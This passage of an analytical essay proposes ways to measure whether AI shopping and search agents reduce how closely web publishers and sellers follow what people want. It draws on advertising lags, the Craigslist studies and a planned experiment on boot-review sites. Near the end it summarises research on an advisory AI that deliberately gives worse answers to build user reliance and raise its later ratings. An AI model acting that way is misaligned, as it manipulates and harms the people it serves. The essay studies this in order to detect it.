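2. Income from those visits falls over the next few quarters. Automated advertising auctions pay for each view, so that money drops at once, but sponsorship deals and subscriptions run until someone has to renew them.
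3. Investment in new material falls over a year or more. Editors work to annual budgets, and a publisher may use up savings before it cancels a programme of boot tests.
4. What people find on the web gets worse later still, as old material goes out of date.

The last step can be slow. Suppose the web holds 100 useful boot reviews. Each year 20% of them go out of date and reviewers publish 20 new ones, so the total stays at 100. Then reviewers start publishing only 12 a year. After one year, 80 of the old reviews are still useful, and the 12 new ones make 92. After two years the total is 85.6, and it eventually settles at 60, because 20% of 60 is 12. A one-year test would therefore find a fall of only 8%, although the total would eventually fall by 40%.

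After *t* years the total is 60 + 40 × 0.8^*t*, so half of the fall takes about three years and 90% takes about ten. The speed depends on how quickly the material ages. The table assumes the same 40% cut in new material for three subjects.

| Subject | Goes out of date each year | Fall after one year | Fall after three years | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone reviews | 50% | 20% | 35% | 40% |
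| Boot reviews | 20% | 8% | 19.5% | 40% |
| Guides to tying knots | 5% | 2% | 5.7% | 40% |

Effects would appear sooner in subjects where pages go out of date quickly, such as phones, than in subjects that change slowly, such as knots. Counting only new reviews, rather than all useful ones, would also show the effects sooner, because new reviews drop by 40% as soon as editors make the cut. Likewise, calculating *R*, the measure of responsiveness, from every up-to-date page about grip would hide a good deal of neglect, because it would include old pages.

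The delays also add up. If editors cut back two years after their readers leave, the total is still 92 three years after the readers left. A three-year deadline is reasonable for *R* measured from new reviews, but much too short for judging the quality of everything a reader can find.

### How slowly advertising followed readers from print to phones

Income can take years to follow a change in readership. In *Internet Trends 2019*, the technology investor Mary Meeker (2019) compared each medium's share of the time Americans spend on media with its share of advertising spending.

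| Medium | Time, 2010 | Advertising, 2010 | Time, 2018 | Advertising, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 8% | 27% | 3% | 7% |
| Radio | 16% | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Television | 43% | 43% | 34% | 34% |
| Internet on computers | 25% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| Internet on mobile devices | 8% | 0.5% | 33% | 33% |

Mobile devices' share of advertising spending took about eight years to catch up with their share of the time people spent on media. In 2018, print's share of spending was still more than twice its share of that time. During a lag like that, a publisher that has lost readers can still afford to serve its remaining readers well.

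Income can also keep falling after readers stop leaving. Nieman Lab's *The scariest chart in Mary Meeker's slide deck for newspapers* (2018) tracks an earlier version of the same figures year by year. Print's share of people's time stayed at 4% from 2014 to 2017, while its share of advertising fell from 18% to 9%.

It is harder to say when the gap closed. The online advertising trade body IAB (2019) found that mobile devices accounted for 77% of Americans' time online in the first half of 2019 but only 69% of online advertising revenue. Across more than 50 countries in 2017, the shares were about 70% and 53%, according to figures from the media agency Zenith that Quartz reported.

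In *On Time, Money and Media* (2019), the advertising analyst Brian Wieser doubts that readers' time drives advertising at all. If it did, radio's gap between time and advertising should have narrowed, but it hardly changed in eight years. Wieser credits the growth of online advertising largely to new companies that built their businesses around it. Eight of them, including Facebook, Amazon and Uber, spent $26 billion on advertising in 2018, up from a negligible amount a decade earlier. He also calls the data on time spent reading print terrible, because people report their own reading time.

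Wieser's objection is a good one, so these figures give only a rough idea of the lag. The lag should also be shorter today, because software can move money between websites much faster than a person can renegotiate a yearly contract. Meeker's slides show that automated buying grew from 10% of the world's spending on digital display advertising in 2012 to 62% in 2018.

### What Craigslist did to local newspapers

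Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, provides better evidence because it began in San Francisco in 1995 and reached other American cities at different times from 2000 onward. Researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to separate its effects from those of the internet in general.

Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, explain how the damage could spread. Newspapers sell copies cheaply partly because readers attract advertisers. When classified advertisers leave, each reader is worth less to the newspaper, so it raises its price, loses readers and then earns less from its other ads. NYU Stern gives their later estimates for newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads: classified ad prices fell by 20.7%, subscription prices rose by 3.3%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display ad prices fell by 3.1%.

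Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, followed more than 1,500 newspapers from 1995 to 2010. People began using Craigslist as soon as a local site opened. Newspapers cut jobs more slowly, and the losses were still growing four years later. On average, newspapers cut about 6% of jobs, and those that had relied on classified advertisements cut 14%.

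Those newspapers cut editors who covered politics, but the study detected no cuts among editors who covered sport or entertainment. Their articles mentioned local members of Congress and candidates about 30% less often, while coverage of national leaders didn't measurably change. Circulation also fell, and the drop grew over the years. The loss came from the sort of people who usually read the news pages rather than the classifieds.

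Split-ticket voting, in which people support different parties for president and Congress, also fell by 13% in areas with the most affected newspapers. The study could measure this only in presidential election years, so if Craigslist reached a town in 2005, the first chance to see any effect was in 2008.

Someone who checked after a year would have missed most of Craigslist's effect on newspapers. Counting newspapers or the pages they printed would not have revealed it at all, because Craigslist had no detectable effect on either number. A test of the web that counted surviving sites or published pages could miss a similar loss.

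These results show that lost income can take years to affect what people read, but they don't show the same for lost attention. Here the advertisers left first, and many readers left later, apparently because the news had got worse. A researcher who saw only that readership and political coverage had fallen might have concluded that editors cut political coverage because readers had left. The two studies also differ on why readers left, since Djourelova and colleagues found no clear rise in subscription prices.

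Whether the newspapers became less responsive is also debatable. Djourelova and colleagues suggest that advertising profits had paid for political reporting that journalists valued more than readers or advertisers did. But some readers evidently wanted that reporting, because they stopped reading when there was less of it.

### Results that first move the wrong way

Some effects first appear to move in the wrong direction. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this happens with technologies that have many uses, such as computers. To benefit from them, firms must first retrain staff, write software and reorganise their work. Official statistics include the cost of this investment but leave out much of what it creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment pays off, which gives the curve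 its J shape.

Similarly, suppose an editor at a boot-review site moves two of its ten writers to a new service that answers agents' questions about fit. The site publishes 20% fewer reviews that year, which looks like neglect, but readers and agents might get better answers two years later. Researchers who use *R* should therefore check what a site's staff are doing before they treat an early fall as harm.

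The J-curve is itself a "not yet" argument. In slides also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) notes that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, despite obvious technical progress. One could explain this by saying that the benefits hadn't arrived yet. The argument is respectable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much output the statistics had missed.

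Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's estimate also limits how much the argument can explain. In the 2018 version, correcting for hidden investment in software, computers and research made US productivity 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. That adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. If official growth fell short of expectations by more than that, something else caused the rest of the shortfall. Supporters of the attention claim should set a similar limit on how large an effect a delay can hide.

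### Cuts that come before the loss

Effects can also appear before AI can do the work, because firms act on what they expect. Kulveit and colleagues call one form of this "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, so human skills decline before then, which makes the switch to AI more likely. Their argument is about skills, but it extends to websites.

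Suppose a publisher is considering spending $50,000 on a laboratory for testing boots. The laboratory would bring in $15,000 a year for five years, for a profit of $25,000. If the publisher expects to lose 70% of its readers after two years, the expected income drops from $75,000 to $43,500, which is less than the laboratory costs. The publisher therefore cancels it before any readers have left.

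If publishers react before readers leave, a simple before-and-after comparison will understate the effect. Suppose *R* fell from 0.8 in 2022 to 0.7 in 2024 as publishers prepared to lose readers, then to 0.6 in 2026 after readers left. Comparing 2024 with 2026 would find only half of the fall. Adjusting for the earlier trend could make the estimate worse. *R* was already falling by 0.05 a year before readers left, so subtracting that trend would leave no effect.

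The same problem can affect comparison groups. If publishers of climbing reviews expect to lose their readers next, they may cut back too, and the gap between climbing and boot reviews will understate the harm. The safest baseline is from before publishers expected any loss, probably before ChatGPT's release. Publishers' budgets and statements to investors could show when their expectations changed.

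Publishers don't always anticipate a threat, and anticipating one doesn't always lead to neglect. Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that newspapers cut jobs in the years before Craigslist arrived, though a local paper could hardly have known when Craigslist would reach its area. Publishers have had far more warning about AI, and some may use that time to attract readers. The news publishers Zhao and Berman studied were adding interactive features and blocking crawlers before AI Overviews launched.

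If publishers cut back but readers never leave, the cuts shouldn't count as evidence for the attention claim. They would be the result of a mistaken forecast, and publishers could reverse them once they noticed the mistake.

### Giving up too early and blaming the wrong cause

Researchers who test too early may conclude that nothing happened when the effect is still too small to detect reliably. Suppose they measure the number of useful boot reviews with a standard error of 4 and count a fall as real only if the measured fall exceeds 8. One year after reviewers cut back, the true fall is 8, so the test has only a 50% chance of detecting it. After two years, the true fall is 14.4 and the chance is about 95%.

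Once the cuts begin, the probability of missing a real effect drops from 50% to 5% within a year, so the "too early" reply from the odds example weakens quickly. The larger uncertainty is how long publishers wait before they cut, and more precise statistics can't remove it.

The opposite mistake is to wait until something goes wrong and then blame lost attention. The fall in print's share of advertising between 2014 and 2017 might have been a delayed response to readers leaving years earlier, but it might equally have come from the new online advertisers that Wieser describes. By 2030 the web will have been through other changes too, perhaps including a recession and many cheap AI-written articles.

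This mistake becomes easier to make the longer people wait. If *R* has a 10% chance each year of dropping noticeably for reasons unrelated to lost attention, the chance of at least one such drop is 27% over three years, 41% over five and 65% over ten. Even if the attention claim guaranteed a drop within ten years, seeing one would multiply the odds on the claim by only about 1.5. If it guaranteed a drop within three years, the factor would be 3.7. Supporters who want a drop to count as more than weak evidence for the claim therefore have to accept a fairly short deadline.

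### When "not yet" is a fair answer

Supporters can fairly answer a disappointing result with "not yet" only if they stated the delay before they saw the result. Meeker (2012) gave such a delay in *Internet Trends*, writing that advertising money would "Follow Eyeballs, it Just Takes Time" and suggesting that mobile devices in the US could earn more than computers within one to three years. The slide didn't define this precisely, but one can compare each medium's share of advertising with its share of people's time. By Meeker's later figures, the two shares became equal for computers in 2015 and for mobile devices only in 2018.

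The forecast was therefore right about the direction but, by this measure, too optimistic about the date. Readers could learn both because Meeker gave a date. Without one, an owner of radio stations could have repeated the same slogan every year from 2010 to 2018 without having to admit that the money wasn't coming.

A supporter of the attention claim should give a delay for each step, the smallest change the data could reliably detect, and a date after which finding no effect counts against the claim. Here is an invented example for a group of boot-review sites that loses half its human visits in January 2027.

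| What should fall | Predicted delay | Predicted fall | Smallest detectable fall | Finding nothing counts against the claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from human visits | Six months | 40% | 10% | December 2027 |
| *R*, measured from new reviews | Two years | 0.20 | 0.15 | December 2029 |
| Number of useful reviews | Four years | 14% | 12% | December 2031 |

The smallest fall researchers can detect matters as much as the date of the test. If they could detect only falls of 20% or more in the number of useful reviews, finding no fall in 2031 would be very weak evidence against the claim, which predicts a fall of 14% by then. They would need better data or have to wait until 2033, when the predicted fall reaches 24%.

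Separate dates also let researchers stop early. If income from human visits holds up through 2027 because the remaining readers spend more, publishers still have a reason to please them, and researchers can conclude that this chain of effects has failed without waiting until 2031. But a fall in income wouldn't confirm the claim unless *R* also fell.

A forecast may miss its date for a good reason that others can check, such as an unusually long advertising contract. But if a supporter simply changes the date from 2029 to 2035 after a bad result, the original forecast still failed and the later date is a new forecast.

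Google released AI Overviews across the US in May 2024, so given the delays in this example, it is already reasonable to look at how they have affected what publishers commission. It is too early to judge their full effect on what readers can find, and much too early to judge Meta's shopping agent, which launched in September 2026. Supporters can still state a delay for results that nobody has collected, preferably based on a precedent such as Craigslist.

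The same rule applies to people who expect agents to make markets more responsive. They can say that better products will take time, as the J-curve suggests, but they also need to name the year when shoppers should start to notice the improvement.

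## Which indicators would give an early and clear signal

Bots' share of web requests is free to look up, but it would be about the same whether the attention claim were true or false. Finding out whether editors still follow what readers want requires running a survey, reading thousands of pages and waiting. Four tests help rank these and the other candidate indicators.

1. The indicator should move early, while there is still time to act on it.
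2. It should separate the attention claim from the purchasing-power account, which means a likelihood ratio far from 1.
3. It should keep its meaning when companies change their definitions or try to improve their scores.
4. Outsiders should be able to get the data without relying on the companies they are checking.

The table applies these tests to nine observations. The brackets show the chance of each observation, first if the attention claim is true and then if the purchasing-power account is true. All the scores are rough judgements.

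| Observation | How soon it moves | Likelihood ratio | Hard to redefine or game? | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots' share of requests rises by 10 points | Weeks | 1.0 (0.9/0.9) | No | Yes, free |
| More searches end without a click | Weeks | 1.1 (0.9/0.8) | No | Partly |
| The price of an advertising view falls | Months | 1.2 (0.6/0.5) | No | Partly |
| Publishers earn most of their income by charging machines | A year or two | 1.2 (0.6/0.5) | Partly | Partly |
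| Advertisers keep spending although people buy less as a result | Months | 2 (0.4/0.2) | Partly | No |
| Agents' choices fall further behind users' own informed choices | Months | 3 (0.6/0.2) | Mostly | Yes, at a cost |
| Returns and complaints stop changing what shops sell | A year | 3 (0.6/0.2) | Partly | Rarely |
| Supply stops following independently measured wants | One to two years | 4 (0.8/0.2) | Mostly | Yes, at a cost |
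| Suppliers earn substantial revenue with no person at the end of the chain | Unknown | 5 (0.25/0.05) | No | Rarely |

### Why the easiest data are the least useful

Traffic data are easy to collect because servers log every request. But they show only that people visit websites less, which is true on both accounts. Logs don't show whether someone gave up because they found nothing useful, so finding that out requires asking users.

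Collecting many weak indicators doesn't solve the problem. Even if they were independent, ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds on the claim by only 2.6, less than the single observation that supply had stopped following people's wants would. And they wouldn't be independent, because one change to Google's results page can move several of them at once.

A long list of indicators also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 10% chance of moving sharply in a given year for reasons unrelated to disempowerment, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Researchers should therefore name their main indicator before they see the data.

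### Counting bots and clicks

Estimates of AI bot traffic depend heavily on who makes them. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a figure from the data company 51Degrees that is about three times Cloudflare's 2025 average of 4.2% of page requests. Growth explains only part of the gap, because 51Degrees estimates that visits from AI harvesting bots rose by a little over 60% in the year.

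A single company can also sharply change the total number of AI bot requests. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that two Meta crawlers made 12.4 billion of the nearly 25 billion requests that the security company DataDome recorded in the third quarter of 2026. If Meta switched them off, the total would fall by about half, but shops would have as many customers as before.

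Dividing bots by whether a person asked for the visit would help. Shrivastava describes crawlers, which collect pages in bulk; fetchers, which look something up because a user asked a question; and agents, which carry out longer tasks. Requests from fetchers and agents give a rough measure of delegated attention. In DataDome's data, agents that work through a browser made 58.2 million requests in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August, but that was still less than 1% of average monthly AI bot traffic that quarter.

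Muse's traffic rose and fell through the day with people's activity, as we would expect if people were delegating their attention to it. In a sample of its requests, 8.9% reached sensitive pages such as forms, logins, shopping carts and payment pages. Most of those requests were for forms. Based on the published proportions, carts, payments and new accounts together made up only about 1% of the sample.

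However, this division works only if researchers can recognise the bots. Muse uses an ordinary browser, so a website can't identify it by name, as it can with a declared crawler. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) describes a report by Thales, Imperva's owner, that covers only AI programs that declare themselves or can be detected. More than 10% of fetchers' sessions triggered Thales's rules for detecting bad bots, so a visit that someone asked for can look like an attack. Some AI companies now sign their bots' requests cryptographically, and wider use of these signatures would make the division more reliable.

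The share of searches that end without a click changes quickly, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed. But it doesn't distinguish people who found the answer on Google's page from people who gave up. It can also fall because people take their questions to a chatbot instead. For example, if 60 of 100 searches end without a click and people move 30 of those 60 to a chatbot, Google is left with 70 searches, of which 30 end without a click. The share drops from 60% to 43%, although websites have gained no readers.

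### Following the money

In Hasan's model, advertising prices fall as agents replace human viewers, but real prices also fall in recessions and when websites add more advertising space. A more useful indicator would be the share of advertising spending that leads to purchases people want and pay for, including purchases made through an agent.

An advertiser can measure how much its advertisements add to sales by switching them off in randomly chosen cities and comparing sales. Suppose a boot maker spends $100,000 on advertising and finds that it brings in $300,000 of sales one year and $150,000 the next. If the company cuts its budget, advertising money still depends on people buying. If it and its rivals keep spending as before, websites have income that no longer depends on whether people buy. Continued spending has a likelihood ratio of only 2, because advertisers may be slow to react,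 as they were with print.

Outsiders can't easily make the same calculation from audience figures. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors. AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, so a login is becoming weaker proof that a visitor is a person.

Publishers' income from charging bots for access is harder to interpret. InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare has suggested bots should pay while people read for free, since bots don't click on advertisements. As with the tolls in Hasan's model, such payments give a publisher a reason to follow people's wants only if they rise and fall with what people ask. Researchers should therefore separate income that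 varies with people's questions from income that doesn't, because only growth in the latter favours the attention claim.

Revenue with no person at the end of the chain would be the best evidence for the strong version of the claim. Payment companies hold the records, and an auditor could take a random 1,000 payments by agents and ask who set each task, who paid and who used the result. Automated processes that their owners have forgotten are hard to classify because somebody's card still pays for them. The auditor could count these payments if the cardholder cancels them after learning about them. Even a large amount of such revenue would show only that suppliers could survive without people, so researchers would still have to check whether suppliers had started to neglect people.

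### Watching what agents and sellers do

*R* is the best single indicator because it measures how far supply follows people's wants, which is what the two accounts disagree about. Its main weakness is that publishers can fake supply. A site could add the word "grip" to forty pages without testing any soles, so researchers should count only reviews that report the reviewer's own test.

The weaker version of the claim, in which sellers learn to please agents at their users' expense, needs a different indicator. Researchers can compare an agent's choice with what its user would choose after trying on several pairs and reading independent tests. In the earlier example, the biased agent's boots were worth $10 more to the woman than the $170 pair she would have found by herself. If the agent's choices were worth only $160 two years later, delegating would have left her worse off than choosing for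 herself.

Surveying users a month after a purchase should be more informative than relying on how satisfied they are at the checkout. The AI company Anthropic studied conversations in which its chatbot might have weakened people's control over their own beliefs or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations well at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice.

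A shopper who presses "buy" herself may still not check the agent's choice closely. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending people examples they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. For example, an agent could occasionally propose boots two sizes too small and cancel the order if the user accepted. A commenter on the post objected that such tests mostly catch mistakes that are easy to stage, and would miss cases where people notice a problem but have reasons not to act on it.

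Returns and complaints are useful only when combined with what a shop does next. A falling return rate could mean that agents are choosing better boots or that returning them has become harder. If customers return 5% of one boot and 25% of another, a responsive shop orders less of the second next season or asks the maker to change it. Researchers could test whether return rates in one season predict changes in stock in the next. Shops hold the records, so outsiders would have to rely on public reviews and listings unless a regulator helped.

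### What researchers have proposed

Most existing proposals measure how much AI does. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. They would also track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and look for early warnings of feedback loops between systems, such as AI's growing part in lobbying. These measures could detect people's role shrinking well before anyone is harmed, but not whether harm follows.

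A survey of what people want can provide the "external reference points" that Kulveit and colleagues say are lacking, at least for a market as small as the one for walking boots. It is much harder to see what could provide them for a whole culture.

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, published a list of research projects that included developing indicators. Of the projects he was not working on, this was the one he most wished he could do. He asked how to build a representative set of indicators, how to allow for important things that are hard to measure, and how to act on indicators without encouraging people to improve the number instead of what it measures. The list does not propose specific indicators.

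Another co-author, David Duvenaud, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that a group was trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The group included Deger Turan, also a co-author, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. Duvenaud called the underlying claims vague and very hard to make measurable, because that requires defining what it means for a group to want something and then working out what would have happened otherwise.

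In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, and none had that name. The closest was the AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI by 2030. The questions include whether OpenAI will pass 15 million business users and whether a company with one employee will reach a value of $1 billion. Both could happen even if markets served people very well. By May 2026 Turan was also presenting employment forecasts, in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Turan, 2026). Those forecasts bear on whether people will have money to spend, which the purchasing-power account depends on, but not on whether sellers will follow their wishes.

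Gondauri and Batiashvili's *The Agentic Economy* (May 2026) brings together official figures on AI investment, firms' use of AI, industrial robots, data centres' electricity use and jobs. They call the study diagnostic rather than causal, and say it doesn't directly measure how much people delegate. They sensibly keep the figures separate, since a single index could hide differences between them. Corporate investment in AI, which they put at $252.3 billion in 2024, would probably be the same whether or not businesses still cared about what their customers need. More useful data, such as how often people override an AI's decision, aren't yet available worldwide.

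*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes more formal measures, which track control instead of use. They identify which groups have enough power to decide an outcome, how small the smallest such groups are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems. A shopper's agent can buy boots without her only if she lets it buy without review, so researchers could track the share of agents' purchases that a person had the power to stop. Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI can gain control by choosing which options people see. Approving one of three pairs gives the shopper less control if the agent has already hidden the best one. These measures could show people losing control of their own purchases, but not how sellers respond.

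Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August, measures the control a person loses to an AI that only gives advice. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of advice it changes to:

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the advice builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance, she will follow the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds and about 83% in the long run.

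The loss is what a user could originally have achieved alone, judged by her original wishes, minus what she can now expect. A helpful AI reduces the loss and can make it negative. Oberman also considers an AI whose user rates its answers more highly the more she relies on it. Such an AI may give slightly worse answers now to build reliance that raises its ratings later. In one numerical example, this strategy is never worthwhile in sessions of 15 rounds, but it is in sessions of 16. An experiment that tests a shopping agent in one short session could therefore miss this behavior, so researchers should follow the same users for months.

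Oberman's measure requires knowing how the person would have managed alone, which will become harder to observe as more people use AI. It doesn't account for the possibility that people lose skills they no longer practise or that the AI changes what they want. Lost skills also affect the shopping comparison. If a shopper has forgotten how to judge boots, the agent's choice will look good compared with what she would now choose unaided, so it should be compared with an informed choice instead. Oberman also says the results cover one relationship between a person and an adviser and don't extend to a whole society.

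### A complete test for walking boots

The triple comparison that outsiders could run needs records of what people wanted before 2023, and it can't separate the effect of losing readers from the effect of the spread of AI-written articles. A randomised experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers can't take readers away from websites, so the experiment would restore some of the readers that sites have lost.

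The attention claim implies that if a site has lost half its human visits, it will follow what people want more closely once those readers return. If the effect of human visits on responsiveness, *b*, is at least 0.3, restoring those visits should raise responsiveness, *R*, by at least 0.15. The numbers in this test are illustrative, and researchers would have to publish their own before collecting any data.

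The sample is 300 English-language sites that review walking boots. Each site earns at least 80% of its income from human visits, through advertisements or commissions, and gets 40% to 60% fewer human visits than in 2022. Each also still employs someone who tests boots and publishes at least 20 new reviews a year. Without that last condition, supporters of the claim could explain a failure by saying that the sites were already unable to recover. If fewer than 300 suitable sites join, the researchers include reviews of other outdoor gear.

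A computer then assigns 100 sites to each of three groups:

- For the readers group, researchers buy enough advertising to bring the average site's human visits back to the 2022 level. They send each person to a page that covers what she is looking for. If a site has no such page, it doesn't get the visit, so sites that cover more of what people want gain more readers.
- Sites in the money group receive a fixed monthly payment, equal to what the average site in the readers group earns from its extra visits. The payment doesn't depend on what they publish.
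- The third group receives neither.

The main comparison is between the readers group and the money group. Both get the same extra income on average, but only the readers group has to attract people to earn it. Comparing the money group with the third group shows what extra money does by itself. Because the groups are assigned at random, AI writing tools should spread about equally in all three.

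A search engine could send these readers for free, but buying them for 100 sites would cost about $2.9 million over two years if the average site needs 3,000 extra visits a month at 40 cents each.

To keep the survey of wants independent of website visits, researchers use the post to recruit 6,000 people who have recently bought boots or plan to, and repeat the survey with 6,000 new people a year later. Respondents say which of 30 features they need, and what they looked for but couldn't find. If a fifth of them need a wide fit, the random error in the change between surveys is about 4%, so a change of 15% or more is very unlikely to be chance. An independent body keeps the list of features secret until the end, so site owners can't tailor their pages to the survey.

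The outcome is *R* in each group. For every feature whose demand changed by at least 15%, researchers compare that change with the change in the number of new reviews that test the feature. *R* is the slope of a straight line fitted through these features, so a site can't raise it by publishing more of everything. The people who count the reviews don't know which group a site belongs to. They also save a copy of each page when it appears, because 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by InfoCom.

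| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Researchers publish the plan and the thresholds, and both sides say whether they accept them |
| April to September 2027 | Pilot study and recruitment |
| October 2027 | Random assignment |
| January 2028 | First survey; readers and payments begin |
| January 2029 | Second survey |
| 31 December 2029 | Readers and payments end |
| 30 June 2030 | Researchers publish the result, whatever it is |

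The reviews come from 2028 and 2029, so editors have a full year with their restored readers before the year their response counts.

| *R* in the readers group minus *R* in the money group | Verdict on the attention claim |
|---|---|
| 0.15 or more | Supports it |
| Above 0.05 but below 0.15 | Undecided |
| Above −0.15 but no more than 0.05 | Counts against it |
| −0.15 or less | Counts against it, and suggests that attention was a misleading signal |

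These thresholds assume a standard error of 0.05 for the difference between the two groups. At that precision, a result of 0.05 or less makes a true effect above 0.15 implausible. If the true effect were 0.20, the test would have an 84% chance of supporting the claim and almost no chance of counting against it. The pilot has to show whether 100 sites in each group are enough to reach this precision. Small sites publish few reviews, so the researchers may well need more sites.

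The test would be void if the gap in human visits between the readers group and the other groups were less than 30 percentage points, measured as a share of 2022 visits. To check this, researchers would exclude visits from data centres, where nearly all of the Muse requests in DataDome's sample originated. The test would also be void if demand changed enough for fewer than eight features, in which case the researchers would extend the experiment once, by one year.

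Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed test would count against the claim half the time, whether or not the claim was true. A result against the claim would then lower its odds from even to about 1 to 8. Supporters would find that result hard to dismiss, because the effect should be easiest to find on sites that depend on human visits.

A result in favour would count less against the purchasing-power account, because that account makes firm predictions only where someone pays. To test it, researchers would need a second experiment with boot shops. They would keep sales equal, vary whether customers browsed for themselves or sent agents, and measure how closely each shop's stock followed what its customers wanted.
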